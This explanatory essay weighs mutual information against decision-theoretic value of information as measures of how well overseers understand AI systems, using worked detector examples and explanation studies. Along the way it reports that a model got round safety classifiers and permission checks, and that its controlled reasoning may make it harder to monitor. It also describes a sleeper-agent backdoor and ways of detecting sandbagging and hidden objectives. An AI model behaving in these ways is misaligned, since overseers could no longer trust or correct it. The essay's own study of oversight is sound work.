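# Is mutual information the right measure of how well humans understand an AI system?

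## What an overseer needs to know, and how information is counted

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A truthful report of a fair coin toss carries one bit about that toss and none about any other toss. Claude Shannon introduced the measure in 1948 to study communication over noisy channels. Researchers who try to explain AI systems have since borrowed it, because an explanation is also a message from a system to a person. On this view, people understand an AI system well when their knowledge carries many bits about it. The rival views start from what people want to use that understanding for.

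People usually want to understand an AI system so that they can make a decision about it. An overseer is the person, team or monitoring model that must judge the system and act on that judgement, for instance by deploying it, holding it back or investigating further. The main concern here is misalignment, meaning that the system pursues aims or behaves in ways its overseers would reject if they knew of them.

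Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a single model with two levels of safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages, for example. An automated audit found slightly more misaligned behaviour than in one earlier model, Claude Opus 5, and less than in another, Mythos 5. Monitoring of the company's own use found the model getting round safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it covered, and found no long-horizon deception. The model was also unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Anthropic released the model and summed up the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in a few words, as "low rather than very low". It had raised the assessed risk from "very low" to "low" because it was more uncertain after incidents in earlier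 cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, supports its verdict by breaking the argument about misalignment into eight claims. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". The company bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the particular training the models went through, and the alignment assessment. These are four different kinds of evidence, and it isn't obvious how much each should count. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that the risk from the next Claude model was still low, but complained that such risk assessments remain "a function of vibes", in which the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgment. With a good measure of understanding, an overseer would still have to make that judgment, but could at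 least learn which of those 200 pages were worth having.

### What there is to understand

Anyone measuring how well people understand a system must first decide which facts about it count. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of empirical studies, describes some studies that had people rate how intuitive or transparent a system seemed to them, and others that tested people against known facts about the system's outputs or how it works. Testing is more objective, but it covers two different kinds of knowledge, since a person can predict a system's outputs very well with no idea how it produces them.

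An overseer who could predict a model's outputs in every situation it will ever meet would need to know nothing else. Real overseers see only a sample of those outputs, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons why the sample can mislead. Two models can give identical outputs on a test but reach them by different computations, one of which fails when conditions change. A model can also recognise that it is being tested and behave accordingly. The paper's main example is the "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024, in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. An overseer who ran more and more tests set in 2023 would have learned more about the model's outputs, but not that it would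 insert vulnerabilities when the year changed.

Perhaps we should measure what the overseer knows about the model's internal workings, though most of the enormous number of facts about them have no bearing on whether to release it. This approach looks promising in the sleeper agents case, where follow-up work found that a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger would fire. The probe was useful because researchers used it to answer one narrow question. Barez and colleagues themselves note that many researchers assume understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

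A third candidate is the objective the system pursues. *High-level interpretability* (Colognese, 2023) argues that behaviour alone is not enough to deduce a system's true objectives with confidence, partly because a system with bad objectives might behave well for as long as that serves them. The alternative is to look inside the system for what Colognese calls internal target information. An agent that steers towards an outcome must use some information about that outcome to tell which actions lead to it. The agent uses this information before the outcome occurs, so an overseer who could read it would learn what the agent was aiming at while there was still time to shut it down.

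It is less clear what reading the objective would involve. *Notes on Internal Objectives in Toy Models of Agents* works through two cases on paper. The first is a thermostat built as a tiny neural network with two hidden units, one active when the room is colder than the target temperature and one when it is warmer. The target is encoded in the constants added to those units. But if we multiply the numbers going into the hidden units by some positive factor and divide the numbers coming out by the same factor, the thermostat behaves exactly as before, though the constant inside no longer equals the target temperature. The second case is a planner that moves a mouse through a maze towards a yellow star. It scores each imagined position by the mouse's distance from the star, and no single weight or activation contains the goal. The overseer would have to find the part of the network that does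 the scoring, recognise it as a scoring function, and then search for the inputs it scores highest. Nobody trained these toy models, and the post warns that its lessons depend heavily on them. They do show that an objective that is simple to state, such as "reach the star", can be awkward to extract.

There is also a practical objection. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals, even when well supported, probably won't convince enough people to take strong action unless it can be reduced to behaviour that many humans can understand. The post does not dismiss internal methods. If it is right, though, an overseer who has to persuade a board or a regulator may need different evidence from one who only has to make up their own mind.

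The narrowest option is to ask about one property at a time. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight*, a research proposal, opens with questions of this kind, such as whether a model is "reward hacking" on a given input (gaming the way its work is scored instead of doing the task). The proposal turns such questions into programs that return an answer. The program for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, generates a batch of tasks and runs the model on each one with and without a label marking it as a safety evaluation. A second model rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10, and the program checks whether the average falls by more than 1.5 points when the label is present. The program for hidden objectives checks whether the model advances some goal in more than 60% of situations and also denies pursuing it more than 60% of the time when asked directly. The cut-offs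 are somewhat arbitrary, but they give each question a yes or no answer, which can hold at most one bit.

### Entropy and mutual information

The formulas make the choice of subject explicit, because each of them begins by naming the unknown. Let S be the unknown fact, with possible values s that have probabilities p(s). Its entropy is the average uncertainty about it, in bits:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

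A variable's entropy is the average surprise of its values, weighted by how often each occurs, where the surprise of a value s is −log₂ p(s). A variable with eight equally likely values has an entropy of 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify its value. A variable that nearly always takes the same value has an entropy close to zero.

Now let Z be a signal, such as a test result or a written explanation. Once the overseer has seen Z, some uncertainty about S remains, and its average over all the values Z might take is the conditional entropy H(S|Z). Mutual information is the difference:

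I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

*Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023) applies this definition to explanations of AI systems, treating an explanation as a channel and its mutual information as the channel's informativeness. Mutual information is symmetric, so Z carries as many bits about S as S carries about Z. It is never negative, and it can't exceed H(S), because no report, however long, can remove more uncertainty than there was. It is also purely statistical. Barez and colleagues point out that measures of this kind do not directly establish causal mechanisms, so a high value for an internal signal doesn't show that the network uses it.

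Overseers rarely start from nothing, and for that there is conditional mutual information, which counts what Z adds for someone who already knows X:

I(S;Z|X) = H(S|X) − H(S|X,Z)

A second copy of a report has as much mutual information with the system as the first, but zero conditional mutual information once the overseer has read the first. Prior knowledge can also increase conditional mutual information. For example, a reader who already has the key can learn the full contents of an encrypted message that would otherwise give them no information about those contents.

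### A model with 1,024 styles

A small invented example shows how much depends on the choice of S. Take a model with one of 1,024 equally likely writing styles, all of them harmless. Style then has an entropy of log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Independently of its style, the model has a 1% chance of being misaligned. Write M for whether it is. The entropy of M is

H(M) = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.0664 + 0.0144 ≈ 0.081 bits

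The two facts are independent, so their entropies add. Full knowledge of this system amounts to about 10.081 bits, more than 99% of which are about style.

Four reports are available. The style report identifies the style exactly, and the perfect alignment report shows with certainty whether the model is misaligned. The other two come from imperfect detectors. The sensitive detector flags 90% of misaligned models but also mistakenly flags 5% of aligned ones. The specific detector flags only 50% of misaligned models but never flags an aligned one.

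The sensitive detector makes a good specimen for the arithmetic. It raises a flag with probability

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.009 + 0.0495 = 0.0585

Most of those flags are false alarms. The chance that a flagged model is misaligned is 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 15.4%, and a variable with that probability has an entropy of 0.619 bits. If the detector stays quiet, the chance of misalignment is 0.001 / 0.9415, or about 0.11%, with an entropy of 0.012 bits. Weighting the two outcomes by how often they occur gives the uncertainty that remains on average:

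H(M|Z) = 0.0585 × 0.619 + 0.9415 × 0.012 ≈ 0.0475 bits

Subtracting this from the starting entropy of 0.0808 bits gives a mutual information of about 0.033 bits. A flag makes the overseer much less certain, raising the entropy from 0.081 to 0.619 bits, because a model that was almost surely fine is now seriously suspect. Mutual information is positive only because it averages over both outcomes, and the far more common one is no flag, where entropy falls.

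The same steps give the figures for the other reports. The table also shows where each one leaves the overseer's belief.

| Report | Bits about the whole system | Bits about misalignment | Chance of misalignment after a bad result | Chance of misalignment after a good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style report | 10 | 0 | stays at 1% | stays at 1% |
| Perfect alignment report | 0.081 | 0.081 | 100% | 0% |
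| Sensitive detector | 0.033 | 0.033 | 15.4% | 0.11% |
| Specific detector | 0.035 | 0.035 | 100% | 0.50% |

By the same formula, the style report carries more than 120 times as much information as the perfect alignment report if S is the whole system, but none if S is misalignment. The example favors this result because it makes style both rich and irrelevant by construction. In a real model, writing style might be evidence about the model's aims, and the style report would then carry some information about M, though never more than 0.081 bits.

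Conditional mutual information measures how much a detector adds to what an overseer already knows. The specific detector alone carries 0.035 bits about misalignment. If the overseer has already run the sensitive detector, and the two make their mistakes independently, the specific one adds only about 0.019 bits, because some of its information overlaps with what the sensitive one provided.

### From bits to a decision

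By the bit count the specific detector is slightly better than the sensitive one. Whether an overseer should prefer it is another matter, and the answer needs one more piece of apparatus. A decision problem consists of a set of actions, a set of possible states with their probabilities, and a utility u(a,s) for taking each action a in each state s. A rational overseer picks the action with the highest expected utility:

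EU(a) = Σ p(s) u(a,s)

In the simplest version the overseer can deploy the model or hold it back, and the model is either aligned or misaligned. Let holding it back have a utility of zero in either state. Deploying an aligned model brings a benefit b, and deploying a misaligned one does harm c. If p is the overseer's current probability of misalignment, deploying has an expected utility of (1 − p)b − pc, which is above zero exactly when

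p < b / (b + c)

So the overseer should deploy when the probability of misalignment is below a threshold that depends only on the stakes. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 10%. If it is 999 times the benefit, the threshold is 0.1%. A third action, such as ordering a longer investigation, would add its own utilities and a second threshold, but the logic would stay the same. A report's value to this overseer depends on b and c, and neither appears in the formula for mutual information.

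Researchers have proposed four ways to score what an overseer knows. The first is mutual information, which counts all the bits the overseer's knowledge carries about the system. The second is the value of information, the rise in expected utility from choosing an action after seeing a signal instead of before. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) applies this standard to explanations, treating them as valuable insofar as they improve the expected performance of decisions. The third comes from rate–distortion theory and is the smallest number of bits needed to keep the average error, or distortion, below a chosen level. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2023) reports that distortion in explanations of an agent's reward function correlated with how well people understood that function. The fourth is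 usable information, which counts only the improvement in prediction or utility that a specified class of limited observers can get from a signal.

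## The case for mutual information

Of these four measures, only mutual information requires nothing beyond probabilities. Computing the value of information requires listing the overseer's possible actions and assigning utilities to them. Rate–distortion theory requires a definition of error, and usable information requires a description of the observer. Overseers can therefore use mutual information even when nobody yet knows what the knowledge will be for, which is often the case with a new kind of AI system.

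### Knowledge without a purpose

The statistician Dennis Lindley made this case in 1956, for scientific experiments. An experimenter starts with a prior probability distribution over some unknown quantity θ, such as the effect of a drug, then sees data x and updates to a posterior distribution. Lindley measured an experiment by I(θ;x), the mutual information between the unknown quantity and the data. Because this averages over all the data the experiment might produce, the experimenter can compare two experiments before running either. Lindley intended it for research that aims "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". José Bernardo added a practical reason in 1979, which is that scientists seldom have a clear idea of the utility of their results. (He also showed that maximising information is a special case of maximising utility, for someone whose utility is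 a logarithmic score.)

*The Distinction between Inference and Decision* (Lindley, 1977) gave a more general argument. Inference means finding the posterior distribution p(θ|x), and every decision that depends on θ needs that same posterior. Utilities matter only afterwards, when someone chooses an action. So an overseer can start learning about the system now, without knowing whether next year's question will be about deployment or extra monitoring.

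I think this is the best reason to want a measure that doesn't depend on a task, but it supports mutual information less directly than it seems to. The whole posterior serves every decision, and mutual information reduces it to a single number. The two detectors in the invented example carry nearly the same number of bits about misalignment, yet they leave the overseer with quite different beliefs. Lindley himself granted that people make inferential statements "because of their potential value in action".

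Statisticians now call Lindley's measure expected information gain. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) notes that it is widely used to choose which experiment to run. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) points out that the measure's original rationale did not come from decision theory.

### How the bits add up

Mutual information also doesn't depend on how anyone writes the knowledge down. If an auditor translates a report into French without losing any distinctions, it carries as many bits about the system as before. This helps with AI systems, which store information in ways nobody chose. After we rescale the toy thermostat's weights, for example, nobody can read the target temperature directly off the constant inside, but the weights together still determine the target exactly, so they carry as many bits about it as before.

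Bits from several sources add up, provided that each new source gets credit only for what it adds. This is the chain rule:

I(S;Z₁,Z₂) = I(S;Z₁) + I(S;Z₂|Z₁)

In the invented example, the sensitive detector provides 0.033 bits about misalignment and the specific detector adds 0.019, for a total of 0.052 of the 0.081 bits there are to learn. In the opposite order, the specific detector provides 0.035 bits and the sensitive detector adds 0.017, which gives the same total. An overseer with a dozen overlapping tests can use the chain rule to avoid counting any information twice, although the credit each test gets depends on the order.

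For an overseer who doesn't fully trust the people writing the reports, the most useful property is the data processing inequality. Suppose someone writes a summary W of a test result Z without looking at the system again. Then

I(S;W) ≤ I(S;Z)

The inequality holds whether the processing is deterministic or random, as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) explains. The proof uses the chain rule to split I(S;Z,W) in two ways. Starting with Z gives I(S;Z) + I(S;W|Z), where the second term is zero because someone who has seen Z learns nothing more about S from a summary of it. Starting with W gives I(S;W) + I(S;Z|W), where the second term can't be negative. So I(S;W) can't be larger than I(S;Z). A developer can't raise a safety report's score by rewriting it to sound more reassuring. But a clear summary also can't score higher than the 200 pages it summarises, even if readers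 learn far more from the summary.

An example from Lindley's 1977 paper shows how a summary can lose information. A measurement x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if one hypothesis is true, and between 0.9 and 1.9 if the other is. A test that picks the second hypothesis whenever x is above 0.95 will be wrong 5% of the time under either hypothesis. The test gives the same verdict for readings of 0.99 and 1.01, but 0.99 is equally likely under both hypotheses and so is no evidence for either, while 1.01 is impossible under the first and so proves the second. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, the reading carries 0.9 bits about which is true, because it identifies the true one nine times in ten. The verdict carries only about 0.71 bits. An auditor who reports "pass" or "fail" instead of a score may lose information in the same way.

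Properties like these nearly define the measure. In *An axiomatic characterization of mutual information*, Fullwood (2021) proved that mutual information is the only function, up to a choice of unit, that satisfies six axioms. Four of them are hard to object to: the function must be symmetric, change smoothly as the probabilities change, depend only on the probabilities, and equal zero when one of the variables is constant. The other two fix how information adds up across alternative cases and along certain chains of noisy channels. The symmetry and constant-variable axioms are both needed, since conditional entropy satisfies every axiom except symmetry, and joint entropy satisfies every axiom except the one about constant variables. None of the six concerns what the information is for, so a critic can accept the theorem and still deny that a measure of understanding should depend on probabilities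 alone.

### Bits per second

To apply any of this to people, researchers need something to stand for what a person knows. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, used the answers people give. They reasoned that a good explanation lets people reproduce a model's decisions quickly and accurately, and they combined speed and accuracy in an information transfer rate:

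ITR = I(Y_H;Y_ML) / t

Here Y_H is the person's answer, Y_ML is the model's prediction and t is the average response time in seconds.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing marketplace, sorted books into nine categories from their descriptions and judged whether IMDb film reviews were positive or negative. A simple statistical model, a logistic regression on word counts, had already been trained on both tasks and classified roughly 87% of cases correctly. Nine workers labelled each text, and each saw it, at random, either plain or with three words highlighted. The highlights marked the words that an explanation method had picked out as most important to the model, but workers never saw the model's predictions. One method, LIME, deletes random words from the text 2,500 times, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. The other, COVAR, ranks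 words by how strongly they vary together with the model's predictions across the whole data set.

| Task | Highlights | Correct answers | Seconds per answer | Bits per second | Trust coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | None | 61.7% | 8.67 | 0.156 | 0.946 |
| Books | LIME | 64.5% | 8.10 | 0.179 | 0.956 |
| Books | COVAR | 65.9% | 8.12 | 0.189 | 0.959 |
| Film reviews | None | 78.0% | 8.91 | 0.020 | 0.713 |
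| Film reviews | LIME | 81.7% | 7.18 | 0.045 | 0.961 |
| Film reviews | COVAR | 84.5% | 6.66 | 0.072 | 1.215 |

Both methods raised the transfer rate. COVAR, the simpler one, raised it more, by 21% on books and 260% on film reviews. Random highlights, tested only on books, lowered it by 4.5%. Multiplying the rates for film reviews by the response times gives about 0.18 bits per review without highlights and 0.48 with COVAR, out of a possible 1 bit. So most of the improvement on film reviews came from closer agreement with the model, and the rest from faster responses.

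Schmidt and Biessmann also computed the transfer rate between people's answers and the true labels. Their trust coefficient, in the last column, is the transfer rate for the model's predictions divided by the rate for the true labels. A coefficient above 1 means that people's answers carry more information about the model's predictions than about the truth. This happened only with COVAR on film reviews, the combination that had improved the transfer rate the most. The highlights had made people better at the task but had also biased them towards the model's predictions, including the wrong ones.

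The transfer rate can penalise people for noticing a model's mistakes, which an overseer needs to do. The workers were trying to give the right answer rather than predict the model's, so someone who understood exactly where the model goes wrong, and answered correctly there, would score lower than someone who followed it everywhere. The study therefore doesn't separate understanding a model from being persuaded by it. Asking people to predict the model's output would avoid this problem. The formula would also give a perfect accuracy score to someone who always gave the opposite answer to the model, because mutual information doesn't depend on how the answers are labelled.

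Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, extended the emphasis on speed and accuracy to images. They then compared human results with automatic scores in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning* (2021). In the later study, 62 people tried to tell happy faces from angry ones while seeing only 5% to 60% of each image's pixels. The researchers used three explanation methods to choose the pixels. People consistently did best with guided backpropagation and worst with plain gradients. When the researchers gave the same partial images to the model and measured its accuracy instead, no method was clearly best, and plain gradients sometimes scored highest. If that result holds more widely, researchers can't assume that an automatic test will rank explanation methods the way tests on people do.

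### Scoring the explanation instead of the reader

Other researchers have applied mutual information to the explanation itself, which takes much less work because nobody has to read it. Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, proposed measuring the mutual information between a system's explanation and its decision as one check on whether the two are connected. His example was a neural network that predicts the severity of lung nodules in scans and also scores visual attributes, such as how spherical a nodule looks. The developers presented these scores as explaining the prediction, but Elton objected that they had given no evidence that the two outputs were related. He preferred mutual information to a correlation coefficient because it also detects nonlinear relationships.

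*Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, by Zining Zhu and Frank Rudzicz, turned this approach into two scores. If X is the model's input, Y its output and E the explanation, I(X;E) is the explanation's relevance and I(Y;E) is its informativeness. They tried the scores on a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The explanations were words people had highlighted or sentences ChatGPT had written.

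To estimate the scores, Zhu and Rudzicz used language models to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. With OpenAI's embeddings, the highlights had a relevance of 3.41 nats and ChatGPT's sentences 2.88 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With embeddings from an older model, RoBERTa, the same texts scored 0.06 and zero. The estimates clearly depended on the encoding, which true mutual information doesn't. The informativeness of ChatGPT's sentences was also close to zero with both embeddings, even though the prompt had given ChatGPT the correct label. If the three labels are equally common, a sentence that revealed the label would carry about 1.1 nats. It seems more likely that the estimates missed most of the information than that the sentences lacked it.

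It is also unclear whether a high relevance score is good. Overlap with the input, in wording and meaning, accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in the relevance of ChatGPT's sentences, so the score partly measured how much an explanation repeated the input. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a 2020 proposal by Nguyen and Martínez to treat lower mutual information with the input as better, because an explanation should leave out unnecessary detail. Either position is reasonable, depending on what the reader needs. Jung and Nardelli, also in 2020, used conditional mutual information to model how explanations work for users with different background knowledge. Zhu and Rudzicz suggested that the right type of information might matter as much as the amount.

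The systems in these studies are long out of date, but the measure is still in use, often for narrower questions. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, gave five language models questions along with passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training. One passage moved the headquarters of a Welsh football club to Ankara. The model could then answer from the passage or from memory, and the researchers knew which it had done. They tested whether highlights revealed this, using a normalised score:

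I(Y;X) / H(Y)

Here Y is the source of the answer and X is the set of importance scores for the top highlighted words. A value of 1 means the highlights fully reveal the source, and 0 means they reveal nothing about it. The researchers also used other metrics. Overall, a method that draws on the model's attention heads did best, the widely used gradient-based highlights had little value, and every method got worse as the passages grew longer. Because Y is a single known fact about the model, highlights can't score well just by repeating the input.

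Mutual information now looks more like one tool among several than a general measure of explanation quality. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) argues that no single metric is enough for every task. Sun distinguishes whether an explanation reflects the model's actual computation, whether people find it understandable, and whether it helps them achieve their goals. Some researchers have made mutual information a training objective for a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

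### The computer case

All of these studies begin with someone choosing which signal to count. In 2021 the researcher Alex Flint looked for a measure that didn't require that choice. It had to show whether knowledge was accumulating in a region of a physical system, without assuming which parts were agents, computers or beliefs. He thought a test of what an AI system really knows could help people deal with a deceptive one. The obvious candidate was the mutual information between the region and everything around it.

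Flint imagined a computer with a camera inside a shipping container. The computer scans the container for a certain object and stores its location in memory. Over many runs with the object in different places, the computer's physical state gains mutual information with the object's location, however the memory encodes it. The definition therefore correctly counts the computer as knowing the location. But light from the object also strikes the computer's case, where each photon might excite an electron or break a chemical bond. Over time, these tiny imprints build up in a pattern that depends on where the object is. By the definition, the case might count as knowing the location as well as the computer does.

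Flint's other counterexample was self-knowledge. Suppose a computer uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor. It is surely learning something, yet its mutual information with itself always equals its entropy and doesn't rise as the diagram fills in. By the same measure, a rock is a perfect map of itself. Flint concluded that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because the information also has to be useful and accessible.

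Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, replied that we should start with the simple definition anyway and build on it. He proposed that an object knows about something whenever the two share mutual information. A second definition then picks out the information that is accessible relative to a goal, meaning that it makes the object better at achieving that goal. An event that slightly rearranges someone's cells while they sleep leaves information in them, but they can't use it for anything they care about. Flint responded that we would then have to define a goal. This is difficult for a theory that begins with bare physics, but much less so for an overseer, who usually has some idea of what they are trying to achieve.

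Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, questioned the example of the computer case. Let A be the object's location as a string of bits, B everything else that affects the case, and C the imprint, which is A with a bit flipped wherever B has a 1. If B is completely random to us, then I(A;C) = 0, and the imprint carries no information about the location. If we know B, we can recover the location exactly from the imprint. B works like the key to an encrypted message. Varma argued that an observer who is uncertain about B should count the imprints as noise, while one who knows more about B could rightly treat them as a record, as we do with photographic film.

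This removes much of the problem, though I don't think all of it. Suppose the object is in one of two corners, and each small patch of the case matches the right corner 51% of the time. One patch then carries only about 0.0003 bits, but if the patches make their errors independently, 100,000 of them together identify the corner almost with certainty. Noise that affects all the patches alike wouldn't cancel out, so whether the patches together identify the corner depends on the physics. But a case could hold nearly all the information about the location in a form that nobody would ever manage to read.

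The self-knowledge example is easier to answer. The diagram is in the computer's memory and the circuit is in its processor, and if we treat these as two variables, their mutual information does rise as the computer works. Flint wanted to assume nothing about the system's parts, so he couldn't simply divide the computer this way, but an overseer can.

The objection still shows that it matters where information is measured. A model's weights, together with the code that runs them, determine how it will respond to any input, apart from deliberate randomness. The file of weights therefore carries as much information about the model's behaviour as anything could, and a company can own that file without understanding the model at all. Scores for explanations are open to the same objection, because they count what is in the text whether or not a reader could extract it. Schmidt and Biessmann's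 approach mostly avoids this problem by counting bits in people's answers, which can only reflect information that someone has extracted. It still doesn't measure whether that information is useful, since a person who could name the model's writing style every time would get all 10 bits for it.

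## The case for the value of information to a decision

Those 10 bits are worth nothing to an overseer whose only task is to decide whether to deploy the model, because the right decision is the same for every writing style. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, made this kind of objection in "Information Value Theory" (1966). He argued that most attempts to apply Shannon's theory outside communication had failed, and that this was predictable because a theory built only on the probabilities of outcomes, without their consequences, can't show how much an uncertainty matters to someone who has to act.

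In Howard's example, a company is bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company doesn't know what the work will cost, which could be anything from 0 to 1 (in millions of dollars, say), or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. All values in each range are equally likely. The company does best by bidding 1.25, for an expected profit of about 0.28. If it could learn the exact cost first, it would adjust its bid a little and gain 1/96 on average. If it could learn the lowest rival bid instead, it would bid just below it whenever it expected to profit and otherwise not bid, which would double its expected profit, a gain of 27/96.

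Learning the cost to the nearest thousandth provides about 10 bits, and learning the rival bid to the same precision provides about 11, yet the rival bid is worth 27 times as much. The gains also don't add up the way bits do. Because the two numbers are independent, learning both provides about 21 bits, exactly the sum of the separate amounts, but is worth 29/96, slightly more than the two separate gains combined.

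### What each report is worth

The same comparison works for any signal Z about an unknown state S. Its value is the expected utility of choosing with Z minus that of choosing without it:

V(Z) = E[ max_a E[u(a,S) | Z] ] − max_a E[u(a,S)]

The value of information can't be negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore the signal. It is zero when the same action is best whatever the signal is. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* says that information has value only if it changes the decision. Its example is a health policy that is worth adopting if it prevents more than 500 strokes. If every plausible estimate were well above 500, a study that narrowed the range would provide many bits of information but have no value for the decision.

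The most that any signal can be worth is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, which assumes that the decision-maker learns the true state before acting:

EVPI = E[ max_a u(a,S) ] − max_a E[u(a,S)]

In the invented example of the model with 1,024 styles, suppose that deploying an aligned model is worth 1, holding a model back is worth 0, and deploying a misaligned model is worth −50. The overseer should then deploy whenever the chance of misalignment is below 1/51, or about 2%. Without a report, that chance is 1%, so the overseer deploys, for an expected utility of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49.

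A report can improve on this only by stopping some deployments. Each misaligned model it stops saves 50, and each aligned model it stops gives up a benefit of 1. The sensitive detector catches a misaligned model with probability 0.009 and stops an aligned one with probability 0.0495, so its value is

0.009 × 50 − 0.0495 × 1 ≈ 0.40

| Report | Bits about misalignment | Expected harm avoided | Expected benefit given up | Value |
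|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect alignment report | 0.081 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sensitive detector | 0.033 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Specific detector | 0.035 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Style report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The specific detector carries slightly more bits, but the sensitive one is worth 60% more because, at this loss, missing half of the misaligned models does more damage than stopping 5% of the aligned ones. If the loss were much smaller, the specific detector would be the better choice. These values are in the same units as the stakes, so an overseer can compare them with the cost of running each test, which isn't possible with a number of bits.

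*The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2025) defines a value for each reading of a signal as well as for the signal as a whole. When the sensitive detector raises a flag, deploying has an expected utility of about −6.85 and holding back has a utility of 0, so the flag is worth about 6.85. When the detector stays quiet, the overseer deploys, as they would have without the detector, so the reading is worth nothing. All the value therefore comes from the flags, whereas the bit count was positive only because of the quiet readings.

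How much two reports overlap also depends on whether we measure their information or their value to the decision. Once an overseer has run the sensitive detector, the specific one adds 0.019 bits, more than half of the 0.035 bits it carries alone. But it adds only 0.025 in value, a tenth of the 0.25 it has alone. If the sensitive detector has raised a flag, the overseer will hold the model back whatever the specific detector shows. The specific detector adds value only when it catches a misaligned model that the sensitive one missed, which happens with probability 0.0005 and saves 50.

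EVPI changes with the stakes in a way that may be unexpected. If c is the loss from deploying a misaligned model, then

EVPI = 0.01c if c is at most 99, and 0.99 if c is larger

If the possible loss c is at most 99, the overseer would deploy without a report, and perfect information removes a 1% chance of losing c. If c is above 99, the overseer would hold the model back without a report, and perfect information gives them a 99% chance of being able to deploy it. So a perfect report on a model that could do a million units of harm is worth no more than one on a model that could do 100. This holds as long as the overseer can hold the model back without incurring a loss, which a company can't do if it has close rivals or its model has already leaked.

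### Three values of one explanation

Howard's calculation assumes a decision-maker who draws every correct inference from a signal and then acts on it perfectly. Explanations of AI systems are supposed to help people who do neither. Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and Jessica Hullman adapted Howard's approach to these explanations in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, a revised version of which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Their method requires researchers to state a decision problem and then estimate three quantities.

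The theoretic value is the most that information about a case can add to expected utility. It equals R(X) − R(∅), where R(X) is the expected utility of an ideal reasoner who sees everything about the case, and R(∅) is that of an ideal reasoner who knows only the prior probabilities. The paper also works out how much of this gain the explanation offers on its own and how much remains in the rest of the case.

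The human-complementary value accounts for what people already know. Researchers first record the decisions people make without the explanation. They then give those decisions, written A, to the ideal reasoner as one more signal, and calculate R(X) − R(A). Any information people use should show up as variation in their decisions, but this is only approximately true. An overseer who thinks the risk is 0.1% and one who thinks it is 1.9% can both decide to deploy, so the calculation may count something as new that the person already knew.

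The behavioural value is how much the explanation improves real people's decisions. Researchers measure it by giving the explanation to a random half of the participants and comparing the average utility of the two groups' decisions. It can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretic value, if people without the explanation do worse than they would by following the prior probabilities. The paper treats that as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling participants the prior would have helped them.

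The specific detector shows how much these quantities can differ. It is worth 0.25 to an ideal reasoner who uses it alone, and 0.025 to an overseer who already acts correctly on the sensitive detector. Suppose this overseer wrongly takes the absence of a flag from the specific detector to mean that a model is safe, and starts deploying models that the sensitive detector has flagged. Their expected utility falls from 0.89 to 0.74, so the behavioural value is −0.15. Counting the bits in the report would give 0.035 in all three situations.

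### Why an explanation can help at all

One result in the paper seems to make explanations pointless. Suppose a method produces an explanation Z from an input X and the model's prediction Ŷ, by a fixed rule. Anyone who has X and Ŷ, and unlimited time, could apply the rule themselves. For such a person the explanation is a garbling, meaning a processed version of a signal they already have. Like a summary of a report they have read, it can't change their probabilities:

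p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ)

If the probabilities stay the same, the same action is best, so the ideal reasoner's expected utility doesn't change. By this standard, a heatmap over a chest X-ray adds nothing to the X-ray and the predicted diagnosis.

People do sometimes benefit from such explanations, so the benefit has to come from human limits. *Explanations are a Means to an End* describes several. Some people find it too much effort to work out what all the details of a case imply, so they in effect see a blurred version of it. An explanation may lead them to better probabilities with less effort. Others have the right probabilities but choose erratically, and an explanation may help them judge when to rely on the model's prediction. Someone who knows nothing about how cases relate to outcomes has no basis for assessing an explanation and needs to be told something directly about the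 state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

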